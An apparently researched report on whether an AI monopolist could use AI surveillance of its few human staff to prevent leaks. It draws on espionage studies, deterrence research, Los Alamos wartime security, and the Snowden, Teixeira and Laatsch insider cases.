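# AI surveillance of a laboratory's own staff to prevent leaks

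## How secrets leave through staff, and the ways to watch for it

An organisation has to share its valuable secrets with the staff who work on them, and any of those staff can pass them on. Governments and companies have long responded by screening new staff, restricting what each person may see and monitoring what people do with their access. Monitoring has always been limited by the need for people to read the logs and messages. AI systems that read text quickly and cheaply could remove that limit.

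The prospect of using AI to monitor staff matters most for an AI monopolist, meaning a company or state that has an exclusive lead in advanced AI, uses AI systems for most of its research, and keeps only a few human staff. No organisation fits that description yet. The question is whether such an organisation could watch its remaining staff closely enough to prevent them from leaking anything useful.

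An insider here is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who had such access in the past. The insider channel is the route by which secrets leave through insiders. Outside hacking and independent rediscovery by a rival are separate routes, and watching staff does little to prevent either. Much of the difficulty in preventing insider leaks comes from knowledge, since a researcher who remembers why a training method works can take it out of the building without copying a file.

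### Who leaks, and why

Most public evidence on people who betray secrets comes from American espionage cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, analyses 209 offenders, 67 of whom began offending in 1990 or later. It includes only people who were caught, and few of them did work resembling AI research.

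Of the 66 recent offenders whose start in spying Herbig could classify, 27 were recruited, 16 of them by foreign intelligence services, eight by friends and three by relatives. The approach can be slow and friendly. Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer who reported to a contact in China, cultivated the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen with restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling, and offered him a future partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan. AI companies now prepare their staff for similar approaches. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Recruiters may also benefit from AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA's revised guidance covers AI used to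 manipulate or deceive.

The other 39 were volunteers, who offered secrets without being asked. *Treason 101*, which draws on older American cases, reports far more disgruntlement and revenge among volunteers than among recruits. Others act from loyalty to a foreign cause. Walter and Gwendolyn Myers, for example, spied for Cuba for three decades without pay. Across both groups, money accounted for 28 percent of the motives that Herbig recorded after 1990, down from 45 percent in the 1980s. Divided loyalties followed at 22 percent, then ingratiation, disgruntlement and the wish for recognition. Coercion was rarely a motive, and 68 percent of the recent offenders received no payment.

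Employees who change jobs are a more ordinary problem. They take what they know to the next employer, sometimes in files and sometimes only in memory, usually to advance their careers rather than to harm anyone. Mint describes frequent moves between AI companies, litigation between Apple and OpenAI over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against an engineer who left for OpenAI.

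Sources who talk to reporters differ from spies in motive and behaviour. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, defines espionage as secret delivery to a party working against one's own country, and leaking as unauthorised publication, usually through the media or the internet. Leakers lack the handler who typically keeps a spy calm and hidden, and in Wilder's account many of them seek attention and leak more and more until somebody unmasks them. Some leakers fit this description less well. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI contract linguist in Herbig's study, gave a blogger some 200 pages of wiretap transcripts partly because he feared an Israeli attack on Iran, so he seems to have been motivated more by policy than by vanity.

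A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing, and may do so by giving the same document to the same reporter as a leaker would, so people disagree about which word applies. According to Herbig, defenders of leakers see them as a check on government overreach, while critics see them as people who put their own moral judgement above rules they had agreed to follow. Software that searches for contact with journalists will find both whistleblowers and leakers. It may also produce a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful speech for fear of being watched or punished. At an AI monopolist, this could harm everyone else, since so few people would be in a position to report misconduct.

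Wilder calls unintentional disclosures "spilling". A conversation overheard in a café or a whiteboard left unwiped can reveal as much as a deliberate leak, and the person responsible shows none of the anger or secrecy that an investigator might look for.

### Three instruments

User behaviour analytics (also sold as UEBA) is software that learns each user's normal activity from logs and flags departures from it. The logs come from user activity monitoring, which records what a named user does on a system, such as keystrokes, screens and file copies. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) devotes a chapter to this monitoring. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, show how the learning works. They divided each user's record into sessions, described each session by 35 features,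 such as counts of particular events, and trained a neural network to reproduce the sequences of innocent users. A large error in reproducing a new sequence serves as the alarm. The data were synthetic, covering 1,000 invented employees over 17 months, so the researchers knew who was innocent, which an employer does not. If someone has leaked since their first week, the software may learn to treat the leaking as normal. It also misses anything that happens away from the system, such as someone memorising a result or writing a note by hand.

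The usefulness of a leak detector's alarms depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of the people being watched who are leaking. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people, or innocent user-days, that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are leaking. When the base rate is very low, even a small false alarm rate can mean that most of the flagged people are innocent.

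Continuous vetting looks at a person's life outside work. It grew out of the security clearance, a government decision to allow a person access to classified information. Investigators used to re-examine cleared people every few years. Continuous vetting (formerly "continuous evaluation") replaces those reviews with repeated automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which can pick up an arrest or a bankruptcy soon after it happens. It cannot detect a grievance that leaves no record, and Wilder lists silent rage over slights, the desire for revenge and deep-seated beliefs among the crises that push people to act. A financial motive can also go unrecorded. Because Kuo was paying for the gambling, a check on Bergersen's debts might have shown little.

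Communications monitoring means that the employer reads or searches staff email, chat, documents and calls. Of the three instruments, it reveals the most about motive and intention, because people write to colleagues about what angers them. Wilder notes that word choice, syntax and tempo can also indicate a writer's state of mind, apart from the content. Low-cost AI review would change this instrument the most, because human reviewers could only sample a large organisation's messages. But the employer can only monitor conversations that leave a trace in its systems. It would miss a talk at the playground, a personal phone, or a recording device of the kind that prosecutors accuse one OpenAI employee of hiding in a conference room.

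### Prevention, detection, identification and deterrence

People who say surveillance "stops leaks" may mean any of four things, and the same tool can be good at one and bad at another.

Prevention means stopping a secret before it leaves. Much of it involves no watching. Under compartmentalisation, each person receives only the information their task requires, so they have less to betray. Prevention also includes blocking a file transfer or arresting a spy before the first delivery. Of the 67 offenders in Herbig's most recent group, the authorities intercepted 19 before they had passed anything.

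Detecting a leak while it is under way limits the damage when secrets leave gradually, as many do. Of the same 67 people, 22 were active for between one and five years, and 12 for five years or longer. Detection helps much less when the secret is a single idea that takes ten minutes to explain.

Electronic records have made it far easier to identify a leaker after a leak. In June 2009 the CIA released a highly classified analysis of North Korea to 95 analysts, and a Fox News reporter published its substance the same day. Investigators compared the building's badge records with the desk telephone calls, computer files and emails of one of the 95, Stephen Kim, and reconstructed three months of contact between him and the reporter. Prosecutors charged Kim in August 2010, fourteen months after the information became public. A laboratory with a few dozen staff would start with an even shorter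 list of suspects, but it might not learn of a leak that never reached the press, since a rival that received a training method would have every reason to keep silent.

Identifying the source of a leak can deter others, because people who expect to be found out may decide not to leak. Otherwise, it does little for an organisation whose secret is already out.

### Why the chance of being caught matters more than the penalty

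The standard source on deterrence is a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarizes its first lesson, that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension, which comes before conviction and sentencing. It explains that apprehension itself brings much of the harm to the offender, through censure from friends and family and lost social and economic standing, and that a longer sentence adds little to it.

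Fairly consistent evidence suggests that harsher punishment does little to deter offending. One careful study that Nagin cites found almost no drop in offending among young people in Florida when they turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Still, the certainty of being caught deters people only if a consequence follows. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a strong incentive to pay.

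Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that perceived certainty matters most but calls the effects weak. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about five percent of the variation in drug use. He also reports a suggestion that a perceived risk below roughly 30 percent may have little or no influence on behaviour. *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), a post from Cambridge University Press, argues that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. If that is right, a ranking of the three is only a rough guide.

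The threshold is hard to reach for leaks. Between 2005 and 2009, according to Herbig, US agencies referred 153 leak cases to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted nobody. An official who knew those numbers had little reason to fear prosecution. Full logging and continuous AI review could in principle raise the odds of being caught well above 30 percent, at least for leaks that pass through the employer's systems. Staff would have to know about the monitoring, because secret surveillance deters no one, and they would have to keep believing that it works. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until the public realised that the risk of being caught was still low, and then offending returned to its earlier level. Staff in a small laboratory would probably learn just as quickly which leaks the system misses.

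Deterrence may work less well on a person who acts from conviction. Tyler finds that it works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but that weighing gains against penalties is not usually central to terrorism. Terrorism is very different from leaking, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nagin's explanation supports the same conclusion, though, because if informal disgrace is the main deterrent, it will have less effect on someone whose friends would approve. The blogger who published Leibowitz's transcripts later praised him in public as a patriot. The prospect of identification is also a weak threat to someone who intends to come forward. Edward Snowden, who disclosed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency in 2013, has spoken openly about what he did. For such people, Tyler's work supports relying on legitimacy, since those who regard an authority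 as fair tend to follow its rules without being watched. Conviction does not rule out regret, as Leibowitz told the judge that he had made a mistake, but he regretted it only after the transcripts had been published.

### How few leaks are few enough

A lasting monopoly requires almost no leaks for many years, whereas an ordinary firm can weigh each reduction in leaks against its cost. If a laboratory keeps 40 people for ten years, and each has the same independent chance *p* of a damaging leak in any year, the chance of no such leak is (1 − *p*)<sup>400</sup>.

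If *p* is one percent, the laboratory should expect four leaks over the decade, and its chance of having none is about 2 percent. Surveillance that halved *p* would reduce the expected number to two. An ordinary firm might consider that worth the money, but the monopolist would still face an 87 percent chance of at least one leak. *p* would have to fall to about 1 in 3,800 per person per year to give a 90 percent chance of no leaks.

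These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for an AI laboratory. In the model, every leak ends the laboratory's lead, but many real leaks would not. A rumour about a release date gives a rival nothing to build with, and a rival would need skilled people and computing power to exploit even a stolen method. A laboratory that keeps advancing can also lose last year's ideas and stay ahead, but a single conversation may reveal enough for a competitor to catch up.

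## Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945: a closed laboratory that censored its mail

The closest precedent for an AI monopolist's isolated laboratory is Los Alamos, the New Mexico site where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. Its staff lived behind fences on a remote plateau, and the Army read their letters and restricted their travel. At least four staff members spied for the Soviet Union, and the surveillance at Los Alamos caught none of them.

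### The controls

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme), at first wanted to put the scientists in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he gave way because of objections from many of the people the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, hoped to recruit. Los Alamos became a civilian laboratory inside an Army post. Everyone needed a security clearance and a pass, and military police guarded two fences, one around the town and one around the technical area. Newcomers gave their fingerprints and signed an acknowledgement of the Espionage Act (Thorpe, *Oppenheimer*, 2006).

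Official mail censorship began in December 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) lists the forbidden subjects, including colleagues' names and professions, the number of people on the project and any detail of the work. Residents posted their letters unsealed, and a censor read each one before sealing it or sending it back. Censors also read incoming mail. The security office reviewed all telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Plain-clothes Army intelligence agents worked in the nearby towns to enforce the travel limits.

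Accounts of those limits differ. According to the Department of Energy's history, residents could leave the area only in emergencies until autumn 1944, and were barred from Santa Fe and Albuquerque even after that. Thorpe describes looser rules, under which people needed special permission only to travel more than a hundred miles or beyond Albuquerque, and laboratory employees had a day off each month to shop in Santa Fe. Thorpe's version fits better with the fact that the spies met couriers in both cities.

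Everyday security was also less strict than it looked. Night patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. A resident quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory repeatedly walked out through the gate and came back through a hole in the fence, until the sergeant realised that he never came in through the gate.

### What four men gave away

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist who arrived with the British mission, did the most damage. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, credits him with a thorough understanding of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Fuchs had also worked on the theory of a uranium enrichment plant. He passed detailed information on weapon design to the Soviets,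 and Yuli Khariton, one of their senior bomb scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

Fuchs gave his courier, Harry Gold, a report in February 1945 while visiting his sister in Massachusetts, and met him again in Santa Fe in June and September. After the war, American codebreakers deciphered Soviet cables that led investigators to Fuchs. He confessed, and the British arrested him in February 1950.

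David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made models of the explosive lenses used in the implosion bomb. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that he also gave the Soviets a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Gold visited him at his flat in Albuquerque on the same trip as the June meeting with Fuchs. Because the two men shared a courier, Gold's arrest in 1950 led the FBI to Greenglass within weeks.

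Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, supplied data on implosion that added to and confirmed what Fuchs had sent. He made his first delivery in New York in October 1944, while on leave, and a courier later met him in Albuquerque. The deciphered cables led the FBI to Hall by the early 1950s, but prosecutors never charged him. The public learned about him only in 1995, when the government released the cables.

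Much less is known about Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who reached Los Alamos in December 1944. He worked in the group responsible for the circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at once. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for the Soviet purchasing agency in New York. Needleman claimed that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb, but a 1947 KGB message described their group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have supplied Soviet military intelligence before the KGB took over the group, and they note that Moscow gave him a medal in 1964. It is still not known where he handed anything over.

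The FBI learned of Seborer's spying in 1955, when Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a Communist organiser who was secretly an FBI informant. By then Seborer had been out of the country for four years. The FBI also had to investigate quietly, because too many questions might have exposed Childs. Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer publicly in 2019, four years after his death in Moscow.

Investigators made these discoveries by reading Soviet cables, questioning an accomplice and running an informant among American Communists. Wellerstein (2015) observes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force listened to telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. An AI monopolist might also learn more about its leaks by watching its rivals than by watching its own staff. But investigators found the Los Alamos spies too late to protect the secret. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in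 1949, before Fuchs was arrested.

### Suspicion in the wrong place

Army security officers spent much of 1943 worrying about Oppenheimer, who had many left-wing associates. Oppenheimer later wrote in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that he had warned a security officer about George Eltenton, who had tried to approach people on the project through intermediaries. He did not tell the officer that he had been approached himself, or that the intermediary was his friend Haakon Chevalier. Thorpe considers the story he told substantially fabricated, and says it set off a large search for a conspiracy that was fictional or greatly exaggerated. The story also made Oppenheimer look worse, and Peer de Silva, the security officer at Los Alamos, concluded that the director was playing "a key part" in Soviet espionage.

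De Silva also argued that the Army should use the suspicion by making clear to Oppenheimer that it could destroy his career. A more obedient director, he argued, might bring the rest of the staff into line. Information gathered to protect secrets had become a way to control the person under investigation, and it was still in use years later. The Famous Trials' *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) includes a house-warming party that he had reportedly attended twelve years earlier.

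None of the four spies had reached Los Alamos by the summer of 1943, so the pursuit of Oppenheimer did not distract anyone from an active case there. But the same reliance on political associations worked badly once the spies arrived, because left-wing friendships were far more common than spying and cast suspicion on many innocent people. Associations did provide some evidence. Several of Seborer's relatives moved in Communist circles, and Clarence Hiskey, who according to the charge letter was at the same house-warming party, later met a Soviet intelligence officer in Chicago.

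Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain. The British security service, MI5, had a German report of this but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities and Britain needed physicists. The physicist Edward Condon recalled in an interview (Weiner, 1968, *Edward Condon*) that the American programme cleared hardly any foreigners, while Britain gave much of its early bomb work to refugees. When the two countries joined forces, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs without investigating him thoroughly themselves.

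The Army gave Seborer technical posts at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and then at Los Alamos. Security officials raised serious doubts about him only in 1949, when he was working at a Navy laboratory. According to Klehr and Haynes, the officials found his Communist connections but no hint of espionage.

### What the controls cost

Condon came to Los Alamos in 1943 as Oppenheimer's deputy and left within about six weeks. The encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon* attributes his resignation to conflicts with Groves over security, and says that Groves had objected when Oppenheimer talked with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's laboratory in Chicago. Condon himself told Weiner that he had several reasons and that no single one had decided the matter. His employer, Westinghouse, wanted him back to work on radar. The site was short of water and power, and secrecy rules kept the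 staff from dealing directly with suppliers, which caused delays. Condon also understood from Groves that anyone who moved inside the fence would have to stay until six months after the war. Los Alamos had no high school, so his daughter would have had to live elsewhere, and his wife might not have seen her for years.

The project also lost useful work because of mistaken suspicion. Security officers at the Berkeley laboratory, another part of the bomb programme, arranged for the Army to draft a young theorist named Rossi Lomanitz. He had designed much of the magnetic focusing for machines that separated uranium, but he had kept most of the theory in his head. Condon, who moved to Berkeley later in 1943, had to work it out from scratch. As far as Condon knew, Lomanitz had committed only minor indiscretions.

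At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer resisted strict compartmentalisation. Technicians and clerks received only the information their tasks required, but scientists had much wider access and discussed their problems at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the scientists talked too much about the wider project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of other sites' engineering details and production schedules, although Los Alamos needed that information.

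Unequal access seems to have limited what some spies could give away. Carr argues that Seborer could have taken only a small fraction of the bomb's secrets, about as valuable as what Greenglass knew, whereas Fuchs knew something about every major part of the laboratory. Carr infers this mostly from Seborer's rank, his assignments and laboratory policy, because nobody has found a record of what Seborer saw. The policy also allowed safes to stay open while an authorised person watched them. Compartmentalisation could not hide the central idea, implosion. In 1956 the laboratory's head of security, Ralph Carlisle Smith, wrote that anyone with a little nuclear physics could have deduced the principle from the information available in the division Seborer later joined. AI companies that restrict access to their projects face the same trade-off between secrecy and useful discussion.

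Reactions to the censors varied. McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* cites the physicist Darragh Nagle, who thought censorship natural in wartime and did not much mind it. Another physicist, Bob Carter, received a letter from his mother with large sections cut out and ran to show Oppenheimer, who confronted the officer in charge. Cutting incoming letters broke the rules Oppenheimer had agreed with Groves. Richard Feynman and his wife, who enjoyed writing to each other in code, had to give the censors a key. Pat Krikorian, a worker at the laboratory, had a brother stationed overseas who claimed in his letters to know secrets about Los Alamos. She feared losing her job and stopped writing to him until the war ended.

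Groves later claimed that the scientists themselves had asked for censorship. He said that rumours of someone secretly opening letters had spread soon after the first staff arrived, and that some of the more thoughtful scientists preferred an official system. He had an interest in telling the story that way, but it is plausible that people would rather have a known rule than wonder who is reading their mail.

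Surveillance did not ruin morale. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that people looked back on Los Alamos as the great time of their lives, and he gave Oppenheimer much of the credit. These memories come from people who agreed to go and stayed, and who believed they were helping to win a war. That belief made restrictions easier to accept than they would be at a company in peacetime.

### What more reviewers could have caught

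Some of the failures happened because there were too few people to collect and compare information. Software that matched entries with exits would almost immediately have detected the man using the hole in the fence. AI could also have listened to every long-distance call. A more important lead came in 1944, when the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from the Soviet agent George Koval or from Seborer, who worked at Oak Ridge until the end of that year. With good access records, AI could have compared the notes with what each worker knew and quickly produced a short list of suspects.

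Good records may not have existed, however. Truslow, who compiled an official history of Los Alamos, found that the staff had conducted much of their business orally to keep it secret and had left no written record of it. An AI reviewer needs written records, so a laboratory that protects secrets by not writing them down also makes its staff harder to monitor.

More monitoring capacity would not have prevented the most damaging failures. None of the known handovers went through the mail, so no number of censors would have found stolen documents there. Fuchs could write out what he understood after leaving the site. British officials had the report about his past and chose to trust him anyway, and an AI system told to discount the same source might have reached the same conclusion. A system trained to treat left-wing friends as a warning sign would have flagged Oppenheimer sooner than the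 Army did.

The total confinement that Condon described was the control most likely to have stopped the meetings in Santa Fe and Albuquerque. But it would have driven away more people like him, and it would only have delayed Fuchs, who still knew how the bomb worked when he returned to Britain in 1946.

Los Alamos also differed from a future AI monopolist in the size of its staff. Thousands of people worked there, many of them on narrow tasks, so compartmentalisation could limit what Greenglass and Seborer knew. If AI systems did most of the narrow work, the few dozen remaining humans might be supervisors with broad knowledge like Fuchs's.

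A smaller staff would still mean fewer potential spies. If Los Alamos had, in round numbers, 4,000 staff for two years, four spies would amount to about one for every 2,000 person-years. At that rate, a laboratory with 40 staff would have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a spy. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it counts only the spies historians have identified, and a rival could concentrate all its recruiting on those 40 people.

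## US classified agencies: recording everything a user does

The censors at Los Alamos could read only what people mailed. US agencies can now record nearly everything an employee does on a classified computer, and a 2014 directive requires them to have that ability. An AI reviewer would therefore have a written record that the Los Alamos censors lacked. Even so, Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch all got classified information out of their workplaces. Monitoring fell short for different reasons in each case, and AI review would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

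### From Manning to a federal requirement

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The Army identified Manning because a stranger she had confided in online went to the authorities.

President Obama responded in October 2011 with an order on the security of classified networks, the White House's *Executive Order 13587*. It begins with the need to share classified information immediately with authorised users around the world, so Obama kept access wide and added more supervision of the people who had it. According to *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service, every agency that used classified networks had to appoint a senior official to oversee sharing and protection, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats,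 and assess its own compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks* adds that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) would jointly develop the technical standards. The NSA itself had a much larger leak less than two years later.

A national insider threat policy followed in November 2012, with minimum standards for the whole executive branch. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists it alongside two documents from February 2014, eight months after Snowden's disclosures. These were a White House memorandum on reducing the risk of the most damaging leaks and CNSSD 504, a directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks.

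NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, explains what the directive demands. An agency must be able to record what an individual does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". It needs five capabilities:

- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications, such as email, chat and data transfers
- capturing screens
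- "file shadowing", which tracks a document even after someone renames or moves it
- linking all of this to a specific user

The bulletin also tells agencies to feed the data into a system that can identify unusual behaviour. These rules apply to classified networks. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* notes that no such directive covers the government's unclassified networks, where people also discuss their work.

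### From a keystroke to an investigator

Suppose a network technician on a night shift searches a classified site for reports about a foreign war, which have nothing to do with his maintenance work. He opens one, saves it under a new name and prints it.

Software on a user's computer can record searches as the user types them, the pages on the screen and the documents the user opens. File shadowing links a renamed copy of a document to the original. The agency then has a record that nobody has reviewed yet.

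Something must then flag the record for attention. This may be a fixed rule, such as an alert for printing at night, or a score for how far the activity departs from the technician's usual behaviour. DTEX's *Proactive Insider Risk Management for the Public Sector* (2024) describes a product that continuously logs basic information about every user's sessions, files and windows, and can add screen video and keystrokes once someone has marked a user for closer observation. DTEX sells this software, so the brochure is evidence of what the product can do, not of how agencies use it.

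Collecting the detail only after an alert saves storage and spares innocent staff some intrusion. But if the technician's searches don't set off an alert, later reviewers will have no detailed record of that night. Cheap AI review would remove one reason for limiting collection, since an AI system could read everyone's full record. But the agency would have to keep far more of what its innocent staff type.

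An analyst who receives the alert has to work out whether the technician had a reason to read the report. The log alone isn't enough to tell, so the analyst also needs to know the technician's duties and what his supervisor asked him to do that night.

If the explanation looks weak, the analyst refers the case to people who can investigate or suspend the user's access. In the Air Force, a central office called the Counter-Insider Threat Hub combines monitoring data with information from commanders, law enforcement, counterintelligence, human resources, and medical and legal staff. A colleague's suspicion takes longer to reach the hub, and anyone along the way can fail to pass it on. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the airman reports it to the wing's information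 protection office, which passes it to a liaison at the major command, who passes it to the hub.

A warning sign can therefore go unrecorded, be recorded but never read, or be seen by somebody who does not act. AI review would help most with signs that are recorded but unread. It can help with unrecorded signs only if the employer also collects more information, and with ignored signs only if its warnings reach somebody willing to act. The three cases below can show how monitoring fails, but not how often it works, because successful monitoring gets less publicity than a famous leak.

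### Snowden: a site without the software

Snowden worked as a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. Agencies had begun installing software to prevent insider leaks after Manning's disclosures, but Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed the latest version in Hawaii before Snowden started his last job there. An official told Reuters that the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. In December, the New York Times reported that investigators might never learn everything Snowden had taken, partly because the site had no up-to-date software for tracking which parts of the network its staff were using.

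If these accounts are right, little evidence was recorded, and even a very capable AI would have had little to read in 2013. But both reports relied on unnamed officials, and the NSA has not published its logs, so some traces may have existed that nobody examined.

Full recording might not have been enough to catch Snowden either. NPR reported in September 2013 that his duties included moving sensitive documents to a more secure part of the network, which gave him an ordinary reason to handle them. To spot the theft, a reviewer would have had to compare the documents he copied with the ones he had been told to move. An AI system could easily make that comparison, which would be tedious for a person, as long as managers wrote their instructions down.

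The gap remained in 2016, when the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the NSA had still not fully deployed technology to oversee its privileged users, meaning administrators and others with unusually wide access. A small laboratory would find complete coverage easier because it has fewer sites and machines, but it would still need to monitor the people who run the systems.

### Teixeira: hundreds of searches and four warnings

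Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. His work required access to a top secret network, which also let him read the intelligence on it. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General, the FBI believed that he began posting classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, as early as February 2022. He started with rewritten text and moved on to photographs of marked documents around January 2023. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, after the documents spread online. Frontline's *Investigating a Massive Online Leak of Government Secrets* reports that he pleaded guilty in March 2024. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

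*Jack Teixeira's February 2022 Logs*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, quotes an FBI agent who watched a specialist audit Teixeira's logged searches four days after his arrest. The audit covered a system that serves the whole intelligence community, and its results went back to 26 February 2022. Teixeira had run hundreds of searches, many about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to emptywheel's *Jack Teixeira Prioritized Deleting Logs from February 2022* (2023). The Inspector General's summary mentions no alert about these searches before the arrest, so it seems no one had reviewed them.

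Of the three cases, this one best supports using an AI reader. Teixeira's job did not require intelligence content, and an AI system could have read his few hundred searches almost instantly. But software that looks only for unusual behaviour might have missed him. The audit found no searches from before the approximate time he began posting, so there may have been no innocent period to compare with. His colleagues were also a poor comparison, because the wing encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand the mission, and some staff believed that a clearance and an account entitled them to read anything on the network. A reviewer that checked whether each person's job required the material would have done better, though it would probably have flagged some of his colleagues too.

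The three people on Teixeira's night crew were sometimes the only ones in the building, and individuals could spend hours alone. The wing did not monitor print jobs, so a member of the crew could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing.

The Inspector General put most weight on the warnings that people ignored. In July or August 2022 somebody saw Teixeira viewing intelligence and told his supervisor, who made no written record. On 15 September a colleague saw him copying information onto a note. His supervisor told him to shred it, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he had shredded it. On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer other questions using what seemed to be top secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his research. On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

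The unit told security officials nothing until then, and the account it gave them was heavily minimised and left out the memoranda that described the incidents. The Inspector General concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately failed to do so. Those who withheld the details feared that security officials might "overreact". However, CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that the supervisors did not know he was posting secrets. They may have thought he was a young man who was too curious.

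The Inspector General estimated that proper reporting could have ended the disclosures several months earlier. The September incident came before Teixeira began posting photographs and about seven months before his arrest. Quick action in September might have kept him from posting them, but he had been posting text since about February.

An AI system monitoring the network could have detected three of the four incidents, because Teixeira was viewing intelligence on a screen each time. It would have missed the fourth, his questions at the briefing, unless it was also monitoring audio in the room. To make a difference, its warning would have had to go directly to the hub, because his supervisors could have played it down as they did their colleagues' reports.

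Letting staff bypass supervisors when they report a colleague would not remove their fear of an overreaction. If security officials respond harshly to every automated alert, staff have more reason to protect a colleague by not reporting what only they have seen. An employer that wants those reports needs to be able to respond mildly, such as by removing access to one system while somebody asks a few questions.

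The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. A wider Pentagon review found no "single point of failure" and proposed a new office to monitor users, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review finds no 'single point of failure' in Discord leaks*. More monitoring would help with the unread searches, but less with supervisors who see a problem and choose not to report it.

### Laatsch: copying by hand

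Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by the security company Bastille (2025), he enabled user activity monitoring on people with access to DIA systems, including some under investigation.

In early 2025, Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified documents, saying he did not share the Trump administration's values. The recipient told the United States. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, cites a Washington Post report that the country was Germany. Laatsch had attached photographs of his identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but the FBI identified him from another detail on one of them, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information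 to a foreign government*. An undercover agent then posed as the country's representative.

Laatsch copied documents by hand at his classified workstation over about three days and took the notes out of the building, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. On 1 May he left nine typed documents for the agent in a park. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he delivered more.

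ALXnow reports that he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. He faces up to life in prison, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

Nothing in the public record suggests that DIA's monitoring picked up his offer, so the agency's own data appears to have lacked the most important warning sign. Checks on his finances would probably have found little, since he told the agent he did not need money and wanted citizenship instead.

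The copying is harder to classify. Writing by hand creates no file transfer or print job, but it takes time. In a message quoted by ClearanceJobs, Laatsch said that many of the documents had taken 40 to 60 minutes each. At that rate, nine documents would take six to nine hours, or two to three hours a day for three days. An AI system that reviewed his screen might have flagged that an IT specialist kept intelligence reports open for so long while typing so little. The same clue would be much weaker in an AI laboratory, where researchers spend hours reading confidential work as part of their jobs.

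DIA cameras also filmed him writing at his desk and hiding the notes. It is unclear whether the cameras were already there or investigators installed them to watch him. The FBI had begun its investigation in March, before the copying described in the court records, so the case does not show whether DIA would have caught him on its own.

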